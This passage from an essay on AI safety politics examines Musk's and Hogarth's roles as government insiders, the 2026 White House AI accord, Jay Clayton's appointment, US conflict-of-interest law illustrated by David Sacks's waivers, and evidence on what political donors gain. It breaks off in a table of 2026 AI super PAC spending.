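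The evidence from that September is stronger. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards for AI, like the one that oversees American brokerage firms. He published the idea on 14 July, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported it, according to Récord's *Musk, Zuckerberg y Jensen Huang presionan a Trump contra nuevas reglas*. The Journal's sources said many other executives liked it too. But Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia raised concerns with Trump in separate conversations, and Trump didn't go ahead.

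Musk sounded different in public. He had ridiculed Jacob Coxon's viral warning that AI could destroy humanity, but when Amodei called for a slower pace of development a few days later, Musk responded "Dario is right". NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set* mentions the endorsement alongside his reported lobbying. This looks like hypocrisy, but he may have objected to the regulator before he endorsed Amodei, since the Journal dated the conversations only to "recent weeks". He could also want a slower pace and still dislike that regulator. NDTV Profit noted that he had not yet followed Sam Altman in backing a federal framework for AI safety.

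In July Musk proposed an alternative in which leading AI companies would review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to delay each other's products or to go easy on a competitor who will soon review theirs. It also isn't obvious who would stop a release if the reviewers disagreed.

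### Why he didn't push for more

Transformer thought it unlikely that people had overstated Musk's influence with Trump, given how much power Musk had over federal spending. The September report supports that judgement up to a point, because Trump took Musk's call and dropped the plan. But Trump was already against regulation, and reinforcing his view takes much less influence than changing it. According to the Journal, Trump's own aides had little success persuading him that AI had serious downsides. Musk might have been able to block almost any AI rule in Washington without being able to get one introduced.

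Transformer's preferred explanation was that Musk was occupied with other priorities. That fits the first half of 2025 well, when he was working to cancel thousands of federal contracts and then broke with Trump over the deficit. It fits 2026 poorly, because by then he had no government job and found time to talk to the president about AI regulation.

By then Musk also had a larger company to protect. He launched xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that called for a pause, and Fortune (2023) contrasted the launch with his earlier remarks about the dangers of AI. Two years later xAI released Grok 4 without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025). The complaint about Hassabis's regulator was that it could concentrate power in xAI's main competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI would be one of the reviewers under Musk's peer review scheme.

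Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to square with this explanation, since the bill would have applied to xAI as well. He may accept rules that bind every company equally but resist any regulator his rivals might run. He could hold that position out of principle or self-interest. His response to a rule that burdened xAI more than its rivals would be better evidence of his motives, but neither SB 1047 nor the proposed regulator would clearly have done that.

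Perhaps Musk's views changed. In the summer of 2025 he said he would want to be around to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That is compatible with putting the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. Someone who thinks the technology is coming anyway, and will probably be wonderful, may prefer building it to spending years trying to hold it back. Musk could therefore be as afraid as before but have less reason to act on his fear.

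An exchange in Musk's court case against OpenAI in April 2026 is slight evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk didn't know off the top of his head, according to AI Chief's *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up*, which reposts The Verge's live coverage. He had posted about SB 1047. It would be odd for someone whose first concern is AI policy to forget that, although people do forget things under hostile questioning.

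Competing priorities probably explain most of Musk's behavior in 2025, and rivalry with the other AI companies most of it in 2026. Both explanations are consistent with his being sincere about the danger. ARI knew that he was afraid of AI and used that to predict what he would ask the president for, but someone with that fear could want a regulator, peer review or a faster xAI. The reader who wanted to hear from Moskovitz first was asking for the information ARI lacked about Musk, which is what policies he would support.

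### Hogarth and the British taskforce

Ian Hogarth had far less money and fame than Musk, but the British government gave him a job entirely about AI. He had co-founded the concert listings company Songkick, invested in dozens of AI start-ups and co-written an annual report on the state of the field. His April 2023 essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, argued that a few companies were racing towards something they didn't understand, with hardly any oversight.

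Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary made Hogarth chair of a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Nobody had to petition for him, because the government had already announced the taskforce, with £100 million to start it, and wanted an outsider who could move quickly. It modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, led by another investor, Kate Bingham. Hogarth would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

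His investments raised the same problem as Musk's, on a much smaller scale. When the government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT) or tools for making them safe. He didn't have to sell every AI-related investment, but those were the ones his decisions were most likely to affect. He could also sell a minority stake in a start-up without losing the qualities the government had hired him for, whereas Musk would have had to give up control of xAI.

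Hogarth used the money to hire technical people governments seldom attract, including researchers from Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2023, at Sunak's international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with Hogarth as chair. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and have released their testing software for free.

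The institute took longer to get access to the models. The leading companies had promised early access in 2023, but Politico reported in spring 2024 that most still weren't letting the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, in joint exercises with its American counterpart.

The Labour government kept the institute after Sunak, its patron, lost the 2024 election. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused it more on crime and national security, and dropped bias and free speech from its work. It still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release.

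Hogarth acted, and his institute has lasted. But his essay had asked for the race to slow down, and the institute measures the dangers of the race without slowing it. Advocates who want a pause could fairly count that as a failure, while those who think governments first need people able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one would count the institute among the movement's best results.

### What Hogarth had and Musk didn't

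The obvious difference between Hogarth and Musk was their jobs. Hogarth had a defined task, a budget and the power to hire. If he had spent six months on something else, Sunak would have had to explain why the taskforce was empty. Musk had influence with the president but no duty to raise AI with him. The post that ARI wanted for Musk would have given him a title and a chance to "shape federal strategy", but MacKenzie's announcement didn't ask for staff or money.

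Musk's time in government supports this reading. Trump gave him the task of cutting federal spending, along with staff and access to the agencies, and he worked hard at it, which shows he was capable of acting as an insider. But he had wanted that job and campaigned for it, so his energy may show only what he cared about most. Someone who put AI first might have asked for the AI job instead.

Sunak's interest in the subject also makes the comparison less clear. He had decided to spend £100 million on AI before he chose Hogarth, and he wanted to host a summit on its dangers. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and repealed it on his first day back in office. If Musk had worked for Sunak and Hogarth for Trump, Musk might well have built something in London, while Hogarth could have had a title in Washington but nothing to do.

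An official job matters less to someone who only wants to stop things. Sacks had given up his post as AI czar two months before he called Trump about the May order. He had no staff working on it and hadn't told the White House he would call. One well-timed phone call can be enough to kill an order, but creating an institute requires someone to find the money, hire people and keep ministers interested for years. This puts recruiters at a disadvantage, because they mostly want things built.

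Much of what the federal government achieved on AI risk in 2026 came from officials whom no safety group had recruited. After the May order collapsed, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, got Trump to sign a slimmed-down version. Under it, the government asked companies for up to 30 days with their new models, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system. The Journal traces much of the alarm in the White House to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws.

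This roughly matches Ngo's prediction that events would make officials worry. It only partly supports his view, because Trump kept turning down the further safeguards that Wiles and Bessent met almost daily to plan.

### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump invited the heads of the big technology companies to lunch. Musk sat on his left and Huang on his right, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also there. Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, and both Musk and Altman had said that safety measures needed time to catch up. If access to the president were the main obstacle for people worried about AI, this lunch should have removed it.

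What came out of it was a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Six executives signed it, for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
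- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord provides for outside audits, which safety advocates have wanted for years. But it is voluntary, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) found no penalties or timeline. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", reports Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

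The accord came from Zuckerberg, not from one of the executives who had been sounding the alarm. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to him. He had talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He then discussed a set of principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Politico, citing five people familiar with the meeting, confirmed the account and called Zuckerberg the chief architect. CityNews lists Zuckerberg and Huang as the two executives who had played down fears of runaway AI.

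Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that after lunch a smaller group moved to the Roosevelt Room, where Huang challenged Amodei over his public statements about what AI could do. Amodei answered that companies should be open about the risks, especially to cybersecurity and jobs. He had signed an accord drafted by people who disagreed with him, after losing the regulator he had supported.

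Amodei may have been right to sign. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop common standards, and the text allows for these to become law later. Zuckerberg himself called the agreement a start. A weak agreement that every major developer accepts could be easier to strengthen than a strong one that three of them reject, but it could also give Congress an excuse to wait. Which of these happens will depend on people outside the talks. So far, Amodei's direct access has got him much less than he asked for.

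### The job goes to Jay Clayton

Five days after the lunch, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar. Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America ahead in AI. He is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Sacks and Huang continue to advise the president on AI.

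Jay Clayton, Trump's new AI czar, isn't who safety advocates had in mind for the job. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in a September CNBC interview he called AI a national security issue and said no American should think a pause was a good strategy. He told The Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first was high. He reasoned that a country in the lead can deal with the dangers better than one that is behind, a view many people at the AI companies share.

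But he has some of what Hogarth had. His force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He answers to Trump and to Wiles, who has been pushing for more scrutiny. His colleagues on the force include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who both run organisations with their own staff.

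Clayton has also been a regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* cites an official count of more than 2,300 enforcement actions and over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits during his time at the SEC. The Korea Times describes his record there as largely pro-business, although he brought cases against the crypto industry. An official who knows how to investigate companies might do more about AI risk than a sympathiser who doesn't. But he might equally spend the 120 days on how to beat China, since Trump's announcement put that first.

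### How much a few cases can show

Musk feared AI but mostly didn't press for safety as an insider, so fear doesn't guarantee that an insider will act. But a rich investor can stay focused on these worries after entering government, as Hogarth did when he spent his time there on little besides AI safety.

They can't tell a recruiter how likely the next person is to act. Suppose Musk counts as one failure and Hogarth as one success, and suppose that beforehand every rate of success from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing one of each is proportional to

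*p* × (1 − *p*).

This peaks at 50%, but it falls so slowly on either side that the middle 95% of the resulting estimate runs from about 9% to 91%. In the earlier comparison between electing an ally and persuading the likely winner, a 1% chance of putting the ally in the White House would then be worth anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91 percentage points. This tenfold range comes from the one number the whole strategy depends on.

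Even this range is too generous, because it treats the two men as random draws from a pool of sympathetic insiders. They are in the sample because they became famous, and a sympathiser who quietly got one good clause into a bill would be left out. The scoring is also arguable. A reader who thinks Hogarth failed because the race didn't slow down would count two failures and no successes, which changes the range to roughly 1% to 71%.

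No one can know how either case would have gone without Musk or Hogarth. Trump would very likely have hired Krishnan and Kratsios without Musk. Without Hogarth, Sunak would still have had £100 million and a taskforce to fill, and another chair might have built much the same institute or spent the money on something more commercial. Both cases, and the way governments usually work, fit the idea that a defined job matters more than a shared fear. They also fit the more ordinary explanation that advisers succeed when their leader already agrees with them.

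Clayton's case could help to separate the effect of having a defined job from the effect of fearing extinction. He has a defined job and no known fear of extinction, and he works under a president who doesn't want new rules. If his report, due around the start of February 2027, recommends mandatory testing or incident reporting, that would be some evidence that the job matters. If it recommends nothing beyond what Trump had already said, it will be hard to tell whether Clayton or the president was the reason.

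## Conflicts of interest and the law on donors in office

A government job like Hogarth's or Clayton's comes with rules about private finances. American law provides several of the "proper mechanisms" that ARI's petition for Musk did not specify. They work much better for a donor who can sell his shares than for one who owns an AI company.

### What an official must stay out of

The main rule is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the title that covers federal crimes. An official breaks it if all of these are true:

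- He works for the executive branch, even temporarily.
- He takes part in a matter "personally and substantially". Advice and recommendations count, so an adviser who never decides anything can still commit the offence.
- It is a "particular matter". The statute's examples include contracts, claims, applications and accusations. Ethics regulations extend the term to rules aimed at an identifiable group, such as one industry. Compulsory safety tests for the few companies that build frontier models would qualify, but a tax cut for every business wouldn't.
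- He knows that he has a financial interest in the matter, or that someone whose interests count as his has one.

The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the rule for the rest of the government, explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that the rule requires a close causal link between the matter and the interest. A decision on chip exports has that link to shares in a chipmaker, but a decision on school science lessons probably does not.

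An official's own interests include those of his spouse, his minor children and his business partners. They also include those of any organisation he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and of anyone with whom he is negotiating a job. The interests of parents, siblings, adult children and friends don't count. The organisations include charities, so an unpaid director of one can have a conflict over money he could never receive himself.

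An offender can get up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page by the federal enforcement tracker TRAC, lists only two for the 2026 fiscal year. Most officials deal with a conflict beforehand by selling the asset, resigning from the outside post or staying out of the matter, and the rest need a waiver.

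The usual waiver comes from whoever appointed the official. After the official fully discloses the interest, the appointer must decide in writing, and in advance, that it is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the official's work. For White House staff, the president has delegated this decision to his counsel, who therefore has to judge the finances of someone the president has already decided to hire.

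Temporary employees on advisory committees can get a waiver more easily. The appointing official certifies that the government's need for them outweighs the possible conflict, so even a very large interest needn't disqualify them. The Office of Government Ethics can also exempt whole classes of small or remote interests, such as shares held through a diversified mutual fund. The public can request copies of individual waivers, though agencies may black out parts of them.

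### Temporary jobs and forced sales

Most of these donors would probably prefer to enter government as special government employees, because they could keep their other jobs. Section 208 would still apply to them, but section 209, which forbids regular officials from taking a private salary for their government work, would not. A think tank could lawfully keep paying an adviser while he worked part-time at the White House. If he remained its employee, its financial interests would count as his under section 208.

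Temporary employees do miss out on one valuable benefit. A regular official who has to sell an asset to avoid a conflict can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital gains tax. Suppose he bought shares for $10 million and they are now worth $100 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, selling them would normally cost him

($100 million − $10 million) × 0.238 ≈ $21.4 million.

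With the certificate, he can postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into government bonds or approved diversified funds within 60 days, and he pays it when he sells those investments. Congress excluded special government employees from this relief, so a rich recruit has to choose between keeping his outside job and postponing the tax.

### David Sacks's two jobs

David Sacks, a billionaire investor who worked with Musk at PayPal, chose to keep his job at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. After Trump named him AI and crypto czar in December 2024, he wrote that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cites reports that his role shrank because he would not give up Craft or become a full-time official.

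His plan left little room for error, because half of the year's 260 or so weekdays is 130, the legal limit for a special government employee. In a second letter, which Senator Warren's office (2025) released that September, Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did the czar's work. But under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts, so a long call from California could count as a day. Neither side published a list of the days he worked, so it is hard to know who was right.

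Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. They sold Craft's holdings too because Sacks was still a general partner there, so section 208 counted the firm's interests as his. He kept stakes in private crypto companies that made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The largest stake that Fortune (2025) lists, at about 2.5% of his investments, was in BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients.

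On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived Sacks's remaining crypto conflicts. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the industry. Sacks can therefore work on rules for crypto companies in general, but presumably not on a contract or investigation involving BitGo alone.

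The counsel relied on how small the crypto stakes were relative to Sacks's other investments, which is a strange way to judge temptation. The richer an official is, the more money he can keep at stake and still pass such a test. If Sacks had $500 million invested, for example, 3.8% of it would be $19 million. Warren couldn't check the figures because Sacks's full financial disclosure was confidential.

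A second waiver covered AI. A White House memo posted in June 2025 indicated that Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, and Axios (2025) thought he had taken steps to reduce the risk of a conflict. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, published that December, Kang, Mickle and colleagues (2025) counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, and classed 449 of them as AI-related. The White House had labelled 11 of those as AI companies and the other 438 as software or hardware makers, though all 438 advertised AI products or had "AI" in their names.

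The larger number probably overstates the problem, because almost every software company in 2025 wanted customers to think it used AI, and the count doesn't show how much any stake was worth. But the White House had conceded in the waiver that many of these companies would probably adopt AI later, so treating them as ordinary software companies made the conflict look smaller than it was.

The investigation also found policies that could help his investments. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady price). BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins, celebrated when the law passed. His spokeswoman said it gave BitGo no specific benefit, called the claim of a conflict inaccurate, and said his government work had cost him money. Kang and colleagues didn't show that he backed any policy to profit from it. Section 208 doesn't require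 proof of that motive, because taking part without a waiver is enough to break it.

In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's ethics waivers a "sham" and compared them to an advance presidential pardon. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, at a substantial cost to his net worth, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers.

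His losses may well be real, but they came from what he sold, so they don't answer Clark's objection to what he kept. He also overstates the ethics office's role. According to Warren's letter, the crypto waiver said that the White House had consulted the office but made the final decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier, so the office, the only independent check, was weak even as a source of advice.

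Sacks announced in March 2026 that he had used up his 130 days. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Zuckerberg and Huang are also on the council, according to Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days*. Because the council is an advisory committee, its temporary members can seek the easier waiver. The czar's job stayed empty until October. Clayton, who now holds it, is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official, so he cannot have the arrangement Sacks had.

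None of these rules apply to someone who only telephones the president, so Zuckerberg could draft the White House accord as head of Meta without selling any of his shares.

### Was ARI right about Musk?

ARI was right that the law allows for conflicts as large as Musk's, but it's much less clear that he could have resolved his own and still been the adviser ARI wanted.

If Trump had made Musk AI czar, section 208 would have applied to both Musk's own stake in xAI and the company's interests, because he owned much of it and ran it. He could have stayed out of every matter that affected xAI, but that would have left him very little AI policy to work on. He could have sold his shares and resigned from xAI if he wanted the post more than the company. The White House counsel could also have waived the conflict, though it's hard to see how anyone could honestly call a controlling interest in an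 AI company "not so substantial".

The easier conflict-of-interest waiver for advisory committee members would have suited Musk best, because it depends on how much the government needs the person. But a committee only gives advice, so he would still have had no defined job to hold his attention.

### If Moskovitz were AI czar

Moskovitz's case would be easier to manage than Musk's. Suppose a foundation holds $100 million of Anthropic shares, Moskovitz and Tuna both sit on its board, and neither personally owns shares in any AI company. Suppose also that a president makes him AI czar and asks him to draft a rule requiring outside audits of frontier models. The couple's actual shares are in a non-profit vehicle, and how closely this example fits would depend on who runs it.

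The rule is a particular matter because it targets a handful of companies. It could raise or lower the value of Anthropic, and therefore the foundation's wealth. Moskovitz is a director of the foundation, so its financial interest counts as his. He would commit a crime by working on the rule, even though he could never receive any of the money.

If he resigned from the board, section 208 would allow him to start work on the rule the next day, even if the foundation kept every share and Tuna stayed on the board. The statute counts a spouse's own financial interests, including a salary that depended on the shares, but not the interests of an organisation the spouse serves. Under a separate ethics regulation, he should still ask for clearance if a reasonable person might doubt his impartiality. And if he had arranged to rejoin the board after leaving government, the foundation's interest would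 still count, because the statute covers future employers and the regulations treat a directorship as employment.

The cleaner solution would be for the foundation to sell its Anthropic shares. That would remove the conflict, and both of them could stay on the board. An ordinary private foundation pays 1.39% tax on its investment gains, so the sale would cost it at most $1.39 million in tax. Someone who owned the same shares personally could owe up to $23.8 million.

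The White House could also give Moskovitz a waiver, and it would have a better argument than it had for Sacks, since Moskovitz couldn't keep any of the gains. His personal shares in Asana would need separate treatment. Asana sells software with AI features, like many of the companies in the dispute over Sacks's holdings.

The foundation's grants to AI safety groups wouldn't create a financial conflict merely because he agreed with the grantees, since a foundation doesn't gain financially when a group it funds wins a policy argument. But the critics of Horizon's fellows were worried about this kind of influence on policy, and a rule about shares would do little to reassure anyone who shared their concern.

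If Moskovitz became president instead, section 208 wouldn't apply to him, because section 202 of the same title excludes the president and vice president from its definition of "officer" and "employee". He could stay on the foundation's board, let it keep the shares and sign the audit rule himself. Bribery law and the constitution's limits on payments from foreign governments would still bind him, and he would have to disclose his finances publicly.

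This exemption exists because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so a president with a conflict can't pass the decision to a colleague as an AI czar can. The Justice Department took a similar view in 1974, when Gerald Ford nominated Nelson Rockefeller, an heir to the Standard Oil fortune, as vice president. Congress wrote the exemption into the statute in 1989. For the Moskovitz draft, the exemption means the fallback job of AI czar would come with stricter financial rules than the presidency.

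### Paying for a campaign

A rich candidate can also spend far more on his own campaign than any donor can give him. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld limits on what donors may give to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates may spend on their own campaigns. It reasoned that a large gift might buy favours from the candidate who receives it, while a candidate who uses his own money depends less on donors. However, a presidential candidate who accepts public funding may spend no more than $50,000 of his own money on his campaign.

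Tuna couldn't add her money to Moskovitz's without limit, because federal election law treats a spouse as an ordinary donor. In the 2026 cycle, an ordinary donor may give a candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. A candidate may normally use half of what a couple owns jointly. For Moskovitz that would still be billions of dollars, so this rule wouldn't stop him.

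The rules on draft campaigns are looser because the person being drafted isn't yet a candidate. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that groups trying to draft Senator Ted Kennedy were not political committees subject to the contribution limits. The Federal Election Commission lets a draft committee use a person's name in its title if the title makes clear that it is a draft committee. A forum contributor who posts a petition and spends almost nothing faces little legal risk.

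The committee has less freedom once the person responds. If Moskovitz began paying for polls to decide whether to run, he would be "testing the waters", and donations from other people would have to stay within the usual limits. He would become a candidate once he was campaigning and had raised or spent more than $5,000. Giving him the petition's list of supporters could then also break the limits. In 2022 the commission advised Ready for Ron, a group trying to draft Governor Ron DeSantis, that giving him its supporters' contact details could count as a contribution subject to the limits. A long list is worth far more than $3,500 to a campaign, so the petition's organisers should get advice before sharing theirs with Moskovitz.

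Charities need to be even more careful. Many AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the charities may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and they can lose their tax exemption if they do. Treasury regulations define a candidate to include anyone whom *others* propose for elected office. A charity that endorsed the Moskovitz petition could therefore break the tax rules even while he was not a candidate under election law.

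The charity's staff could sign the petition in their own time, as private citizens. The charity itself could publish research on AI policy and do limited lobbying for bills. Backing ARI's petition would have been safer, because presidential advisers are not elected. An advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as campaigning isn't its main activity.

### What voters would accept

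Sacks's case shows that a lawful arrangement may do little to reassure people. He had waivers for the interests he kept, but critics saw the waivers themselves as the scandal. His friends in the technology industry thought he was making sacrifices to serve his country. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of the technology industry, told NPR that he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest.

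People seem to find a conflict of interest more troubling when they already dislike the official's policies, and Moskovitz should expect the same reaction. An opponent of AI regulation could describe the Anthropic shares as his reason for wanting audits, while a supporter might point out that he had given them away. Most voters wouldn't follow the distinction between owning shares and sitting on the board of a foundation that owns them. As president he could lawfully ignore the conflict, and his opponents could campaign on that.

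He could make their job harder by selling the shares before he announced a campaign or accepted a post. If he waited until reporters asked about them, the sale would look like an admission.

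## What money and access have bought

Most rich donors never take a government job. Instead, they spend money on elections, hire lobbyists and ask for meetings. AI donors on both sides did a great deal of this in 2026, but who won may not show what the donors got. Political scientists have tried for decades to draw that inference about other kinds of donors and found it surprisingly hard.

It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, because donors choose whom to support. Suppose Dario Amodei gives money to a senator who has worried about AI for years, and she then votes for mandatory testing. She might have voted the same way without it. Donations can also seem less effective than they are. If donors mostly give to politicians who doubt them, and win some of them over, the politicians who received the most money may still look less friendly than average. Kalla and Broockman (2016),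 in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cite a survey of research on campaign money in which more than three quarters of the results were inconclusive or contradictory.

### What the word "donor" is worth

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted U.S. representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It approached all 191 representatives of one party who hadn't already cosponsored it. In each district, it first found about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

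The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, and chose one from each group at random. Those 64 offices got an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors", while the other 127 got the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. Everyone who would attend was a donor, so only the label differed. CREDO sent one reminder, and the researchers counted three weeks of silence as a refusal.

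| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Anyone down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The label barely changed the chance of getting a meeting, but it did change who attended. It produced about one more meeting with a member or chief of staff for every ten requests, a gap that would appear by chance less than 1% of the time if the label had no effect. The result for members alone is less certain because it rests on five meetings in one group and three in the other, and chance would produce such a gap about 7% of the time.

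The attendees were ordinary people whose names the offices didn't know in advance, and the email didn't claim that they had given to the representative. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers invite readers to imagine how much more easily big donors get a hearing. That seems right, and Moskovitz's meeting with Biden is consistent with it. But the attendees were also constituents, and CREDO presented them as part of the representative's political base. Moskovitz lives in only one district, and the experiment doesn't show how a representative from another state, or a Republican who dislikes his politics, would answer his email.

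It is also unclear why the donor label worked. Offices may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. The second explanation is more innocent, but people who can't afford to donate lose out either way.

Better meetings didn't noticeably help the bill. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. Congress never voted on the bill. Nine cosponsors are too few to rule out an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that donors get access, but it reveals almost nothing about what they do with it.

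### From a meeting to a law

Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* also explains that scholars have found it easier to show that lobbyists get a hearing than that they win votes. Amy McKay's *What do campaign contributions buy?* (2018) reports that research on Congress has largely failed to find that contributions from political action committees systematically change what legislators do. These committees can give a candidate only limited sums, so the finding may not apply to a super PAC with $50 million.

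Money may also matter less than the number and variety of people on each side. *Partners in Advocacy* draws on a study of 98 randomly chosen federal issues between 1999 and 2002, which included interviews with more than 300 advocates. Officials responded to the full set of advocates on each side of an issue, and any single group's resources made little difference. If AI policy works the same way, a donor might do more good by helping unions, churches and national security experts make their own case than by paying for a larger AI safety lobby.

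A plan for AI shouldn't rely heavily on the 3.5-to-1 advantage for opposing lobbyists that Kuperman's essay attributes to McKay. Any such number is an average over particular past proposals, and it counts lobbyists without considering how skilled they are or how many voters agree with them. It is more believable that opponents have some advantage. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which found that companies that expected the bill to cost them money lobbied more effectively than other companies.

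Blocking a federal bill is easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president. AI safety advocates usually treat this as bad news, though it helps them when they are defending existing state laws. California and New York already regulate AI developers, and Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, would need a new federal law to get what it wants, a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The Senate's removal of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025 suggests that the defenders' advantage can be large.

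### A candidate who pays for himself

A donor can avoid depending on other politicians by running himself. Michael Bloomberg tried this on an unprecedented scale in the 2020 Democratic primaries. He entered in November 2019, spent about $1 billion of his own money and rose to the mid-teens in national polls. His polling qualified him for a televised debate in February, where Elizabeth Warren and the other candidates immediately attacked him. He won only American Samoa on Super Tuesday and left the race the next day.

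Moskovitz could match that spending with about a tenth of his personal fortune, but he would start from a much weaker position than Bloomberg, who had been mayor of New York for 12 years. The attention Bloomberg received is more discouraging for a draft campaign. He cared a good deal about gun control and climate change, but his rivals and the press wanted to discuss his wealth, his policing record and his treatment of women. Someone who runs to publicise AI risk may likewise draw attention mostly to himself.

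Bloomberg's campaign alone can't settle whether personal wealth wins elections, since he entered late and the party's moderates united behind Biden in the last days before Super Tuesday. The general record of rich candidates is also hard to interpret, because they often fund their own campaigns when other donors have declined to. In 2026 the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he was a Republican in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

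### What the AI networks spent

Two rival networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Public First followed a few months later to counter it, and each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. NDTV Profit (2026) gives figures for both, compiled just after the vote on 3 November:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
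|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

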